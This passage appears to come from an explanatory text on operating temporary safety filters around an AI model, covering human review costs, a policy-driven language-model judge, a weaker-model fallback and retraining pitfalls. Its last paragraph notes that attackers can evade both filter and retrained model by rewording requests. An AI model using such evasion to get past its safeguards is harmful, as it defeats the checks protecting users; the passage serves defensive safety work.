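Sending the matches to human reviewers would do better still if they have time. At 0.3 units per review, 220 reviews add 66 units, for a total of 666. This assumes that the reviewers are always right and that the system holds each item until they decide. A language-model judge could take over some of this work, because the operator can add the new harm to its written policy the same day. This works only if the judge's verdicts change when the policy does.

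Another option is to make false alarms less harmful by having a less capable model answer flagged requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An operator with this fallback can use a broader filter.

For the most dangerous kinds of harm, these measures may not be enough. If a miss were more than about 96 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging everything would do less harm overall than using any threshold on the verifier's scores. The operator would then do better to suspend the affected feature, or restrict it to trusted users, until the new model is ready.

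The examples a temporary filter catches all share the feature it detects, so a model retrained only on them may learn that feature instead of the harm. Attackers can then get past both the filter and the model by changing their wording. The operator should therefore keep labelling a random sample of passed items, and add harmful examples that the filter missed and benign ones that it caught to the training data. Before removing the filter, the operator should test the new model without it, because the filter could hide the model's misses.
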